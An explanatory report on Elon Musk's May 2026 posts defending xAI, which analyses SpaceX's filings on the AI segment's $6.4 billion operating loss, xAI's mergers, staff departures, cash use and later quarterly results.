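# Elon Musk's May 2026 defense of xAI after a $6.4 billion operating loss and staff departures

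## What did Musk say in May 2026, and which company was he defending?

xAI is the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. It develops Grok, a family of AI models and the chatbot that runs on them, and since February 2026 it has belonged to SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company. On May 26, 2026, Musk defended xAI's prospects on X, the social network that SpaceX also owns. He promised never to give up, asked to see where things stood three years later, and recalled that people had once written off SpaceX too.

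Six days earlier, SpaceX had published the results of its AI business ahead of a public share sale, including an operating loss of about $6.4 billion for 2025. More than 50 researchers and engineers had left since February. Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, was renting data centers that xAI had built to train Grok. Musk was replying to a friendly remark about computer hardware, but within two days news reports had linked his posts to all of this, so he seemed to be responding to the loss and the departures.

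### The exchange with Diamandis

The remark came from Peter Diamandis, executive chairman of XPRIZE, which runs prize competitions for new technology. He also hosts the podcast Moonshots with Peter Diamandis, on which Musk has agreed to give a long interview once a year. The two men are on friendly terms. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Diamandis teased Musk that money was about to lose its value just as Musk was becoming a multi-trillionaire, and Musk cheerfully agreed.

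FindTube's *Elon Musk Doubled Down On This Massive Bet*, the transcript of a video whose host read the posts aloud, shows their order most clearly. Diamandis wrote that Musk didn't need to run the best AI model and should control the best hardware. He pointed to the chipmaker Nvidia, which is the most valuable company in the world even though few people use its AI models. "The hyperscaler play works," he concluded. A hyperscaler is a company such as Amazon or Microsoft that runs data centers on a huge scale and rents out the capacity.

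The American Bazaar (2026) printed the fullest text of Musk's answer, which began, "What you say is true, but nonetheless our AI will be great." He said it was an open question whether it would be the best, but that he would "never give up. Never." He also wrote that "Space(XAI) is only 3 years old," half as old as Anthropic and a quarter as old as OpenAI. Those ratios are roughly right, since OpenAI dates from December 2015 and Anthropic from early 2021. The story took its headline from his closing request, "Let's see where things stand 3 years from now."

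Musk made the comparison with SpaceX in a later post, which International Business Times UK's *'xAI Is Half The Age Of Anthropic, OpenAI Is Four Times Older'* quoted at length. He wrote that SpaceX "had achieved nothing of note after 3 years" and that people thought it was dead at six years, after three failed launches in a row. He added that readers might have noticed that "things are different now". The American Bazaar also reported that Musk cited the growth of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to more than 10 million users. The other two accounts do not include this claim, so it may come from another post or from the reporter's own summary.

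When Musk opened with "What you say is true", he was agreeing with Diamandis that a company can win on hardware without having the leading model. His reply implied that Grok was not yet the best, but he did not say so outright. The video's host took it as an admission and told viewers that xAI was clearly behind. The American Bazaar described Musk as responding to criticism that compared Grok unfavorably with ChatGPT and Claude, which would make his opening words a direct admission that Grok was worse. But Diamandis's comment, as the host read it out, mentioned neither rival.

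The word "nonetheless" is more telling because it shows that Musk accepted Diamandis's reasoning but declined the way out it offered him. Diamandis had suggested that SpaceX would prosper by renting out computing power and that the quality of Grok would hardly matter.

Earlier in May, commentators had begun to write as though Musk had already left the AI race. Liang (2026), in *Musk's xAI exit shows Anthropic's AI strength*, argued that he had abandoned competition at the frontier and become a "compute landlord". Krietzberg (2026) titled an article *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* Musk's "I will never give up" reads naturally as a reply to such articles, even though he attached it to a supporter's post.

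Musk's three-year deadline falls in May 2029, but he did not say how success would be measured, whether by Grok's ranking, revenue or share of users. "Great" could describe almost any outcome short of closure. Under the terms SpaceX first disclosed, Anthropic's rental agreements also happen to end in May 2029.

### From xAI to SpaceXAI

The company Musk was defending had changed owners once and its name once in the four months before he wrote, which helps explain the odd spelling "Space(XAI)".

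Musk announced xAI on July 12, 2023, to work out "the true nature of the universe". Eleven co-founders joined him, most of them researchers from the leading laboratories. He had sat on OpenAI's original board until 2018 and had invested early in DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google later bought (Pastis, 2023, *Elon Musk once said 'with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.'*). He had also spent years warning about the dangers of AI. According to Liang, he quietly registered xAI while calling for a pause in developing large models.

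On March 28, 2025, xAI acquired X, formerly Twitter, which Musk already owned. The deal valued X at $33 billion, according to the technology site Glitchwire. It gave xAI a steady supply of new text and a way to offer Grok to hundreds of millions of people. It also combined a young research laboratory with a social network that had been running since 2006, which complicates every later statement about what "xAI" earned or lost.

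SpaceX then acquired xAI, including X, on February 2, 2026, paying in its own shares. Straight Arrow News' *SpaceX IPO filing shows big AI hopes and steep losses* (2026) put the value of SpaceX after the deal at about $1.25 trillion. That figure covers the whole combined company, but Glitchwire attached it to the transaction, which makes it sound like the price of xAI.

Musk's stated purpose was to put data centers in orbit, where they would run on sunlight. Fortune (2026) reported in March that he considered this the cheapest way to produce computing power for AI. SpaceX has since told investors that it expects to start launching such satellites as early as 2028. Some of those investors would have preferred to buy the rocket company alone. In Axios' *SpaceX deal for xAI puts Elon Musk to the test*, Michael Sobel of the investment firm Scenic Management contrasted the excitement over "a clean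 SpaceX IPO" with the warier mood about a bundle of merged companies. (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.)

On May 6, Musk wrote on X that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company" and would become SpaceXAI, a label for SpaceX's AI products, according to China Daily's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026). The same day, a statement on xAI's website under the new name announced the first agreement with Anthropic. The legal entity still existed on June 1, when SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) used "xAI" for X.AI Holdings LLC and its subsidiaries and described xAI as a pillar of the business. So xAI stopped being a separate organization with its own brand on May 6, but the older name is still clearer for the laboratory that makes Grok.

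That history explains the spelling "Space(XAI)". Musk took the new name and put brackets around the part that was three years old. International Business Times UK missed the brackets and reported that SpaceX was only three years old, though it dates from 2002. The same article contradicted this by quoting Musk on the state of SpaceX after three years and after six, and its own headline correctly applied the age comparison to xAI. The error matters because Musk was comparing a young company, xAI, with an older one, SpaceX, that had also started badly, and the comparison makes no sense if SpaceX is the three-year-old.

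### The filing of May 20

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Its main part is the prospectus, which describes the business, its accounts and its risks. SpaceX filed confidentially on April 1 and made the document public on May 20, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX had never had to publish its accounts because it was private, and Via Satellite's *SpaceX's IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company's Financials* (2026) called the filing the first real look at them.

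Five terms from the filing recur in everything that follows.

- **Segment:** a part of a company whose results the company reports separately. SpaceX has three: Space (rockets and spacecraft), Connectivity (mainly Starlink) and AI, which takes in Grok, X and the data centers.
- **Operating loss:** the amount by which the costs of running a business exceed its revenue, before interest and tax. For the AI segment in 2025 this was $6.355 billion, on revenue of $3.2 billion.
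- **Capital expenditure:** money that a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. It does not count against the operating result at once; the company spreads the cost over the years in which it uses the asset.
- **Compute:** the processing capacity that a developer needs to train and run AI models, in practice buildings full of specialized chips with their networks and power supply. xAI's are in the Memphis area and go by the names Colossus and Colossus II.
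- **Frontier model:** an AI model among the most capable at a given time. SpaceX's own glossary is less neutral, defining the term as a leading-edge language model "such as Grok", which settles by definition the very point that Diamandis and Musk had left open.

The $6.4 billion is the AI segment's operating loss for calendar year 2025, before SpaceX owned xAI. SpaceX's filing includes that year's results because Musk controlled SpaceX, xAI and X. When companies under common control combine, the accounts treat them as if they had always been together, so SpaceX recast its past figures to include both xAI and X. This accounting explains why some reports wrongly described the figure as a loss "since the merger". All of 2025 came before xAI's merger with SpaceX, and the recast year also includes the months before xAI merged with X on March 28.

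The same recasting makes xAI's youth, which Musk cited in its defense, a weaker explanation for the loss. xAI was three years old, but the segment that lost the money also includes X, which was about twenty.

### How the posts became an answer to the losses

On May 28 the news agency AFP sent out the account that many readers saw. Free Malaysia Today was among the outlets that ran it, under the title *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble*. AFP opened with Musk insisting that xAI remained a serious competitor, and supported this with his pledge never to give up. It left out the line "What you say is true" and did not mention Diamandis. Instead, it wrote that the pledge came after SpaceX had disclosed in its prospectus that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for access to the Colossus data centers.

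AFP next reported the $6.4 billion loss and then the departure of more than 50 researchers and engineers, before returning to Musk, who "urged patience". It quoted the line about SpaceX's first six years from his follow-up post before the request for three more years, which he had written earlier in his reply to Diamandis. Run together in that order, the two sentences look like a single considered response to the bad news.

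Each fact in the account is correct, and "came after" is literally true. The doubts about xAI were real, and Musk plainly knew of them. But the way the account arranges these facts leaves out the question he was answering. The arrangement may also have contributed to the "since the merger" error. AFP gave no period for the loss, and its next sentence counted departures "since SpaceX absorbed xAI in February", so a hurried reader could easily apply that date to the loss too.

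The loss is in SpaceX's filing, but the count of departures comes from reporters. On June 16, four days after SpaceX's shares began trading, a shareholder group complained to the SEC that the company's paperwork did not mention the departures of xAI's co-founders, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

Neither Reuters nor AFP quoted Musk in the week of May 28 on the size of the loss or on the people who had left. That Thursday, he posted about the Anthropic agreement, writing that SpaceX had committed for only 180 days and that "we might need it back at some point". A Reuters report, published in Hong Kong by The Standard as *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*, pointed out that SpaceX's filing did not mention a six-month lease. AFP also quoted part of the post. Musk denied, apparently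 on the same day, that SpaceX had lowered the valuation it was seeking, according to Basenor's *Musk Denies SpaceX Lowered Its IPO Target Price* (2026), but that source is a retailer's blog and weak evidence.

One possible explanation for his silence is securities law. After a company publicly files a prospectus and before it takes effect, the SEC discourages the company's managers from promoting the shares, and most of them say as little as they can. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Said to Notify Employees of Quiet Period Ahead of IPO* (2025) reported that SpaceX had told employees in December 2025 not to discuss the offering, including the company's growth or valuation, and that the instruction covered social media, according to one person familiar with it. A chief executive who followed the same advice would not debate an operating loss on X.

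Musk did not follow it, however. Dakin Campbell, a finance reporter at The Information, pointed out that Musk's posts about Anthropic contained terms that should have been in the prospectus from the start, and that SpaceX later amended the document to include them. Since Musk was willing to disclose contract terms during a share sale, legal caution alone does not explain why he held back on the loss. Via Satellite noted that SpaceX's filing had warned investors that Musk's statements might affect the business or the share price, for better or worse.

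Musk had already addressed the departures in February, when he told a staff meeting that some people were "better suited for the early stages of a company" than for the later ones, according to a New York Times report relayed by Energy Daily. He was then attributing the turnover to growth, but by March he was blaming the way he had set up the company. He wrote on X that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, Fortune reported. When AFP quoted that sentence in May, it gave the date and the part about rebuilding but left out the admission that xAI was not built right, which is franker than anything Musk wrote to Diamandis.

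## What made up the $6.4 billion operating loss?

Most of the loss came from developing Grok. The AI segment spent $5.064 billion on research and development in 2025, more than its revenue of $3.201 billion. The segment would have lost money even without that spending, and up to a fifth of the loss stems from Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022, before xAI existed.

The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from SpaceX's amended prospectus of June 1 and a later amendment that reports the same AI results.

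| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Mar 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 2,323 | 1,728 | 1,844 | 443 | 343 |
| AI solutions and infrastructure | 638 | 892 | 1,357 | 284 | 475 |
| **Revenue** | 2,961 | 2,620 | 3,201 | 727 | 818 |
| Cost of revenue | 1,655 | 1,687 | 2,178 | 451 | 456 |
| Research and development | 186 | 1,176 | 5,064 | 908 | 2,379 |
| Selling and administration | 1,081 | 1,105 | 1,827 | 300 | 463 |
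| Restructuring | 237 | 213 | 487 | 4 | −11 |
| Write-down of the Twitter brand | 3,775 | – | – | – | – |
| **Operating loss** | 3,973 | 1,561 | 6,355 | 936 | 2,469 |
| Segment adjusted EBITDA | 1,222 | 347 | −1,237 | −112 | −609 |

Cost of revenue is the expense of running existing products, such as data centers, card fees and payments to people who post on X. Research and development is mainly spending on training Grok. Selling and administration covers sales staff, lawyers, accountants and content moderation. These costs and restructuring totaled $9,556 million in 2025, or about $2.99 per dollar of the segment's revenue, up from $1.60 in 2024.

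Even without research and restructuring costs, the segment lost $804 million in 2025. On the same basis, and excluding the brand write-down, it made $225 million in 2023 and lost $172 million in 2024. Ordinary running costs were therefore outgrowing sales too, which makes it hard to treat the whole loss as an investment in future models. Some of those running costs do belong to Grok. SpaceX attributed $412 million of the 2025 rise in cost of revenue to infrastructure and cloud computing for its growing subscription business.

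### Why the loss quadrupled in a year

Between 2024 and 2025 the segment's revenue grew by $581 million and its costs by $5,375 million. Research accounted for $3,888 million of the extra cost, and SpaceX traced that increase to three causes:

- $1,673 million more depreciation on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models;
- $1,440 million more for infrastructure and cloud computing, which includes computing power that xAI rents from other companies;
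- $775 million more for pay and allocated overheads.

SpaceX depreciates servers and networking equipment evenly over five to six years, so $1 billion of equipment adds between $167 million and $200 million to each year's costs. A server that starts running in October adds only a quarter of its yearly charge to that year's loss. SpaceX's servers and networking equipment, most of them presumably xAI's, rose from $6.9 billion at cost to $22.7 billion during 2025, so that year's loss includes only part of a full year's depreciation on the machines xAI had by December.

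The chips' five-to-six-year life is also management's estimate. If they became obsolete after three years, their yearly depreciation would be at least two-thirds higher.

Much of the increase in pay was in shares. Share-based pay in the segment rose from $16 million in 2024 to $1,063 million in 2025, an increase equal to about three-quarters of all the additional pay and overheads SpaceX lists for the segment. Paying people in shares uses no cash, but it reduces existing shareholders' stake in the company.

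Selling and administrative expenses rose by $722 million, including increases of $519 million in pay and $189 million in legal expenses. SpaceX did not link the legal expenses to particular cases in its discussion of the results, but in April 2025 a jury awarded $105 million against Twitter, now X, in a patent case, and in November the judge added $67 million in interest. In December the European Commission fined X and related parties €120 million under the EU's rules for online platforms.

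SpaceX recorded $487 million in restructuring costs for settlements with former Twitter employees who lost their jobs in the layoffs that began in 2022. The charge was not severance for the dozens of researchers who left xAI in early 2026. The segment paid $212 million in cash under the restructuring program during 2025 and still owed $443 million at the end of the year.

### The smaller loss that SpaceX also reports

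SpaceX also reports a smaller loss for the same year, using a measure called segment adjusted EBITDA. EBITDA is earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization (the equivalent of depreciation for things without physical form, such as a brand or a customer list). SpaceX's version also excludes share-based pay, restructuring costs and write-downs. SpaceX starts with the operating loss of $6,355 million and adds back $3,568 million of depreciation and amortization, $1,063 million of share-based pay and $487 million of restructuring costs. This leaves a loss of $1,237 million, about a fifth of the operating loss.

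Each of these adjustments can be justified. The Twitter settlements are little guide to Grok's future, and xAI has already committed most of the money behind the depreciation charge. But chips are the main thing an AI developer uses up, so a measure that leaves them out understates what the business costs to run.

Adjusted EBITDA also treats rented and owned hardware differently. Suppose xAI rents computing power for $500 million a year, then replaces it with its own chips, which depreciate by $500 million a year. Its operating loss stays the same, but its adjusted EBITDA improves by $500 million because that measure includes rent as a cost and excludes depreciation. As xAI relies more on chips it owns, the gap between the two figures will tend to widen.

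The operating loss excludes interest, which SpaceX reports only for the company as a whole. Interest came to $1.945 billion in 2025, up partly because the AI segment borrowed to pay for GPUs. The operating loss also excludes most of the segment's $12.7 billion of capital expenditure that year.

But the loss also includes charges unrelated to building AI. When Musk bought Twitter, accountants assigned values to its users, technology and advertiser relationships, and those values have been amortized since. SpaceX's amortization came to $786 million in 2025, and judging by the list of assets, nearly all of it belongs to X. That amortization and the layoff settlements, both results of the Twitter purchase, account for about $1.3 billion of the loss.

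After subtracting that amount, the segment still lost about $5.1 billion. This figure is a better starting point for judging xAI than $1.2 billion because it still includes the cost of the chips.

### The write-down of 2023 and the two mergers

Without a write-down of the Twitter brand, the segment's losses rose steeply every year, from $198 million in 2023 to $1,561 million in 2024 and $6,355 million in 2025, as did its research spending. The table's 2023 loss of $3,973 million is misleading because $3,775 million of it, or 95 percent, was that non-cash write-down. SpaceX's accounts had valued the brand as if it would last indefinitely, but its life became limited when Musk renamed Twitter as X in July 2023.

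The write-down appears in SpaceX's accounts because SpaceX recast its past results to include X and xAI. According to its note on the basis of presentation, it carried over the assets at the values in those companies' own books for every period in the filing. Because xAI began operating in March 2023, the 2023 column covers a full year of X but at most ten months of xAI.

The $6.4 billion is not a loss "since the merger", but the table gives a rough idea of what the segment did lose after each of the two mergers:

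- **SpaceX and xAI, February 2, 2026.** Of the periods in the table, only the first quarter of 2026 includes any time after this merger. If the segment lost money at an even daily rate, about $1.6 billion of that quarter's loss fell after February 2.
- **xAI and X, March 28, 2025.** The segment lost $936 million in the first quarter of 2025, nearly all of it before this merger. That leaves about $5.4 billion for the rest of the year.

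### How much of the loss was xAI's?

SpaceX does not publish separate accounts for xAI and X because, SpaceX says, its combined accounts already include them. As a result, reporters have often attributed the whole segment to xAI. Via Satellite, for example, described the $3.2 billion of revenue as coming from "the recently acquired xAI company". This is legally correct, since xAI owned X when SpaceX bought the company, but most readers will think of the laboratory that makes Grok, which earned only a small part of that revenue.

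Advertising on X brought in $1,844 million in 2025, or 58 percent of the segment's revenue. The other revenue line, "AI solutions and infrastructure", includes Grok subscriptions and the fees developers pay to use Grok in their own software, but also X's premium subscriptions and the licenses X sells to companies that want its posts as data. SpaceX says substantially all of the segment's revenue in 2023 and 2024 came from X.

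That was still nearly true in early 2025. *New financials from Musk's X debt sale show changing company* (Arroyo, 2025) reported that X took in $91 million from data licensing and subscriptions that February. In the first quarter, the segment's whole "AI solutions and infrastructure" line averaged $95 million a month. One month is a small sample, but the gap leaves very little room for revenue from Grok. Grok's revenue is also hard to separate from X's, because X's paid premium service includes access to Grok.

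The Innovation Attorney, a newsletter, complained that SpaceX discloses neither Grok's subscription revenue nor what xAI earns from developers. The published changes in revenue still allow a rough estimate of how much developer revenue grew. Revenue from "AI solutions and infrastructure" rose by $465 million in 2025, including $365 million from subscriptions to X and Grok and $88 million from data licensing. That leaves $12 million of the increase for everything else, including developers' fees, so sales of Grok to developers barely grew unless another item in that category shrank.

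Internal documents obtained by Bloomberg give more direct evidence. They show that xAI had revenue of $107 million and a net loss of $1.46 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Musk’s xAI reports $1.46bn quarterly loss* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report. A net loss, unlike an operating loss, includes interest and tax. X alone had revenue of about $752 million and a net loss of $577.4 million in the same quarter, according to Bloomberg figures cited in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk’s X Shows Revenue Growth And Early Stabilisation*. Bloomberg attributed X's loss largely to restructuring.

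| Third quarter of 2025, $ million | xAI | X |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 107 | about 752 |
| Net loss | 1,460 | 577 |

On these figures, X earned seven-eighths of the revenue, and xAI accounted for about 70 percent of the combined loss. xAI's costs, including interest, were nearly $15 for every dollar of its revenue. The whole segment's $2.99 in costs per dollar of revenue looks moderate mainly because that revenue includes X's advertising and subscriptions.

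When Reuters asked xAI about the documents, the company replied "Legacy Media Lies" but did not dispute any particular number, according to RTÉ's *Musk's xAI quarterly net loss widens to $1.46 billion*. The Irish Times and RTÉ both compared the $1.46 billion loss with an earlier quarterly loss of $1 billion, but The Irish Times placed that earlier loss in the first quarter of the year and RTÉ placed it in the second.

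SpaceX's filing, released four months later, gives some support to the overall picture. MediaPost's *X Reportedly Has First Major Revenue Hike Under Musk* put X's 2024 revenue at $2.6 billion, and SpaceX reported $2,620 million for the whole segment. For 2025, Bloomberg's nine-month totals were over $2 billion for X and over $200 million for xAI. That leaves a little under $1 billion of the segment's 2025 revenue for the fourth quarter, which is plausible because advertisers spend most at the end of the year. If xAI's fourth-quarter sales at least matched those of the third quarter, its 2025 revenue was over $300 million, about a tenth of the segment's total.

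The costs are harder to split between X and xAI, but most appear to be xAI's. The whole segment spent only $186 million on research in 2023, including xAI's first months. If X's own research spending stayed at or below that level, at least $4.9 billion of the segment's $5.1 billion in research spending in 2025 went to AI. The restructuring charge, however, was entirely X's.

X may even have made money on the measure SpaceX prefers. The Arizona Daily Star, which also ran Bloomberg's report, said xAI had an EBITDA loss of $2.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The whole segment's adjusted loss for the full year was only $1.2 billion, so something must have offset xAI's losses, and X is the only candidate.

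The two measures differ, because SpaceX's version leaves out share-based pay and Bloomberg's may not. But even if the $2.4 billion included all of the segment's share-based pay for the year, removing it would leave xAI with a loss of more than $1.3 billion by September, larger than the segment's loss for all twelve months. X would therefore have made a profit unless xAI had a profitable fourth quarter, which is very unlikely given its record. Some of X's apparent profit could be money from xAI, however, because the two companies did business with each other. SpaceX cancels out such payments in the combined accounts, but Bloomberg's separate figures may include them.

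This split partly supports Musk's defense that xAI is young, because the young laboratory did run up most of the loss. But it also shows that most of the revenue that made the laboratory look like an established business came from outside it.

xAI also lost more in 2025 than it had planned. According to the Arizona Daily Star, xAI told investors in June 2025 that it hoped for $500 million of revenue that year, and by September it had reached a little over $200 million. It had forecast an EBITDA loss of $2.2 billion for the full year and passed that figure in nine months. But its gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service, rose from $14 million in the second quarter to $63 million in the third.

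### The first quarter of 2026

The segment lost $2.469 billion between January and March 2026 on revenue of $818 million. It was now spending about $4.02 for every dollar it earned. The loss was 164 percent larger than a year before, but that comparison exaggerates how fast losses had grown recently, because spending had already risen sharply during 2025. The loss was 37 percent larger than the average of $1.8 billion a quarter over the last nine months of 2025.

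Research again accounted for most of the change. It cost $2,379 million, almost three times the segment's revenue. SpaceX attributed $908 million of the increase over the previous year to GPU depreciation, $301 million to cloud computing and data center costs, and $262 million to pay. The higher depreciation is a delayed effect of the 2025 purchases. Depreciation and amortization in the segment reached $1,493 million in three months, a yearly rate of nearly $6 billion, compared with $3.6 billion in all of 2025. Segment adjusted EBITDA, which excludes these charges, was a loss of only $609 million.

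Cost of revenue hardly moved, partly because an $89 million rise in creator payments and card fees happened to coincide with an equal fall in amortization of technology from the Twitter purchase. Those assets became fully amortized in 2025.

Revenue grew by 12.5 percent. Subscriptions to X and Grok brought in $177 million more than a year earlier, and revenue from "AI solutions and infrastructure" exceeded advertising revenue, which it had not done in any of the three previous full years. Advertising revenue fell by $100 million, which SpaceX blamed on a rebuild of X's advertising system that briefly disrupted sales. Subscriptions and data licensing accounted for all but about $2 million of the growth, so developers were still not buying much more of Grok than before. These results do not include Anthropic's rent because SpaceX signed that agreement on May 3.

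## Who pays for the losses, and can they continue?

Investors and lenders pay for most of the losses. Starlink's profits are too small to cover what SpaceX spends on AI, and without new money the company would have run out of cash by about the end of June 2026. It raised $85.7 billion in a share sale that month. Since then, rent from other AI developers has brought the AI segment to roughly break-even. So SpaceX can afford its current operating costs, but it can't keep building at the pace it plans for 2027 unless revenue grows very fast or investors put in more money.

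### The cash behind the loss

The $6.4 billion operating loss includes the cost of chips only as they depreciate, but SpaceX pays for them much sooner. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz listed capital expenditure of $12.7 billion for the AI segment in 2025, compared with $4.2 billion for Starlink and $3.8 billion for rockets and spacecraft. AI accounted for about three-fifths of this spending and 17 percent of revenue.

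A rough figure for the cash the segment used starts with segment adjusted EBITDA, which leaves out depreciation, and subtracts the full price of the new chips and buildings:

−$1.2 billion (adjusted EBITDA) − $12.7 billion (capital expenditure) = −$13.9 billion

So the segment used about $14 billion in 2025, more than twice its operating loss. The sum leaves out interest and cash restructuring payments.

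Fourteen billion dollars a year is just under $1.2 billion a month. In June 2025 Bloomberg reported that xAI was spending $1 billion a month, and Musk called the report nonsense. Bloomberg's figure was close to the full-year average, and if anything low. But the spending was very uneven. By the same calculation, the segment used about $900 million a month in the first quarter of 2025, only $340 million a month in the second, when Bloomberg published, and $1.7 billion a month in the second half. Musk's objection therefore has some support only if it is judged by the second quarter alone. xAI by itself probably used more than these figures show, because they include X's probable profit on the adjusted measure.

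The segment spent $7.7 billion on data centers and equipment in the first quarter of 2026. Its total cash use was $8.3 billion that quarter, or $2.8 billion a month, and rose to $14.7 billion in the second quarter, more than in all of 2025.

### Where the money came from

SpaceX reported a 2025 operating profit of $4.4 billion in Connectivity, Starlink's segment. That is less than a third of the $14 billion, and Starlink also has to pay for its own satellites. Commentators usually name Starlink as the source of the money. Tunguz wrote that "Starlink funds the enterprise", and The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* called it "the cash machine funding everything else".

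The gap widened in 2026. In its second-quarter results, SpaceX (2026) gave adjusted EBITDA and capital expenditure for each segment, which allows the same sum for all three over the first half of the year:

| January–June 2026, $ billion | Adjusted EBITDA | Capital expenditure | Cash left over or used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 4.7 | 2.7 | +2.0 |
| Space | −0.6 | 2.2 | −2.8 |
| AI | 0.5 | 23.6 | −23.0 |

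Starlink's surplus didn't fully cover the rocket business, let alone AI.

SpaceX first covered the difference from its savings. It began 2026 with $24.7 billion in cash and had $15.9 billion on March 31, according to the data site StatMuse's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp Class A Common Stock*. In that quarter, its capital expenditure exceeded the cash from its operations by $9.1 billion. In the second quarter the shortfall was about $16 billion, twice the company's revenue, according to Martin Peers's *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises*. That was almost exactly the cash SpaceX had at the end of March. When Musk told Diamandis on May 26 that he would never give up, the company was about five weeks from needing outside money to keep its promise to build.

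SpaceX raised about $85.7 billion by selling 638.9 million shares in June, according to its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The company called this sum "gross" in that announcement but "net" in its August results, so it is unclear whether the banks' fees have been deducted.

Borrowing was the other large source of money. On June 23 SpaceX (2026) announced the terms of its first bond sale, $25 billion of debt that falls due between 2031 and 2056. The average interest rate is 5.855 percent, or nearly $1.5 billion a year. SpaceX said it would first repay a bridge loan, a short-term loan used until a company can arrange longer financing, so much of the $25 billion was not extra money. Its debt and finance leases rose from $22.9 billion to $39.4 billion in the first half of 2026. It owed $13.3 billion of that to related parties, meaning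 lenders with close ties to the company or its managers, up from $4.5 billion.

Investors and lenders supplied $100.3 billion in those six months, after repayments, and the company's own operations supplied $3.5 billion. SpaceX ended June with $100 billion in cash and marketable securities (investments it can sell quickly). Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) said the thing to watch was how quickly SpaceX would spend that money.

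None of this money is earmarked, and SpaceX also needs it for Starship, its largest rocket, and for new satellites. But AI accounted for 83 percent of capital expenditure in the first half of the year, so investors who bought shares and bonds in June are probably paying mostly for data centers.

### The results since March

The AI business that Musk was defending in May looked very different by October.

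| $ billion | 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| AI operating result | −6.4 | −2.5 | −1.3 | small profit (estimate) |
| AI capital expenditure | 12.7 | 7.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| SpaceX revenue | 18.7 | 4.7 | 7.8 | 14.6 |
| SpaceX operating result | −2.6 | −1.9 | −0.1 | 2.8 |
| SpaceX net result | −4.9 | −4.3 | −0.5 | 4.4 |
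| SpaceX capital expenditure | 20.7 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| Cash at end of period | 24.7 | 15.9 | 93.5 | 51.3 |

In the second quarter, revenue in SpaceX's AI segment more than tripled from the first. SpaceX attributed $1.6 billion of it, or 62 percent, to new agreements to rent computing power to other companies, a business that had barely existed in March. Everything else in the segment, including advertising on X and subscriptions to Grok, brought in a little under $1 billion, compared with $818 million in the first quarter. That growth was far too small to explain the segment's improvement. With the same costs and no new rental agreements, the segment would have lost about $2.9 billion, more than it lost in the first quarter.

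Research spending fell by $201 million between the two quarters, while the cost of revenue rose by $650 million. SpaceX did not link the two changes, but xAI may have stopped training Grok on some chips and rented them to other developers. The depreciation on those chips would then move from research to cost of revenue, which would explain part of the fall in research spending.

SpaceX made its first profit as a public company in the third quarter. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reported that AI revenue reached $7.56 billion and passed Starlink's for the first time in 2026. SpaceX now calls the segment Super Intelligence. Advertising supplied $538 million and "solutions and infrastructure" $7.02 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). SpaceX credited the growth mainly to rental agreements, wider use of Grok and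 its purchase of Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool.

In the second quarter, sales in that category other than the new rental agreements came to about $600 million. Even if those sales doubled in the third quarter, rent and Cursor together would have brought in about $5.8 billion of the $7.02 billion. Rent was very probably the larger part, but Cursor makes the split harder to estimate than it was in the summer.

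The AI segment's operating result also has to be calculated. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion and Connectivity made $2.37 billion, which leaves about $420 million for AI and Space together. EconoTimes reported that the AI segment's costs rose by $4.6 billion from a year earlier, and those costs had averaged $2.8 billion a quarter in the second half of 2025. On these figures, the segment spent about $7.4 billion and made a profit in the low hundreds of millions. A loss as large as the second quarter's can be ruled out, because Space would have had to earn nearly $1.7 billion on revenue of $1.77 billion.

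The $4.4 billion net profit is a weaker sign of health than it looks. It is $1.6 billion higher than the operating profit, so more than a third of it came from outside the company's operations. (Gerut compared it with a loss of $5.5 billion a year earlier. That figure is the size of the improvement; Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* (2026) gives the loss as $1.1 billion.)

Boucher reported that Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's finance chief, told analysts on October 20 that capital expenditure would rise to between $35 billion and $40 billion in the fourth quarter. That would bring the total for 2026 to at least $83 billion, four times the figure for 2025. The company also forecast revenue of $33 billion to $37 billion for the first quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Plans $35 Billion to $40 Billion in Fourth-Quarter 2026 Spending* (2026). The midpoint is 2.4 times its revenue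 in the third quarter of 2026.

### How long the money could last

At the AI segment's second-quarter rate of cash use, the $100 billion that SpaceX held in June would last until about March 2028, more than a year short of the May 2029 date that Musk's request implies. At the segment's slower 2025 rate, it would last seven years.

A better estimate has to allow for the new revenue and the higher spending, but first it needs a starting balance, which is uncertain. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the third quarter reports cash of $51.3 billion on September 30, down from $93.5 billion three months earlier. Running and expanding the businesses explains only about $11 billion of that $42 billion drop, the difference between capital expenditure of $19.6 billion and adjusted EBITDA of $8.8 billion. The rest could have gone into marketable securities, which the accounts list separately from cash,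 or into acquisitions and debt repayment. If all of it went into securities, SpaceX had about $89 billion available to spend.

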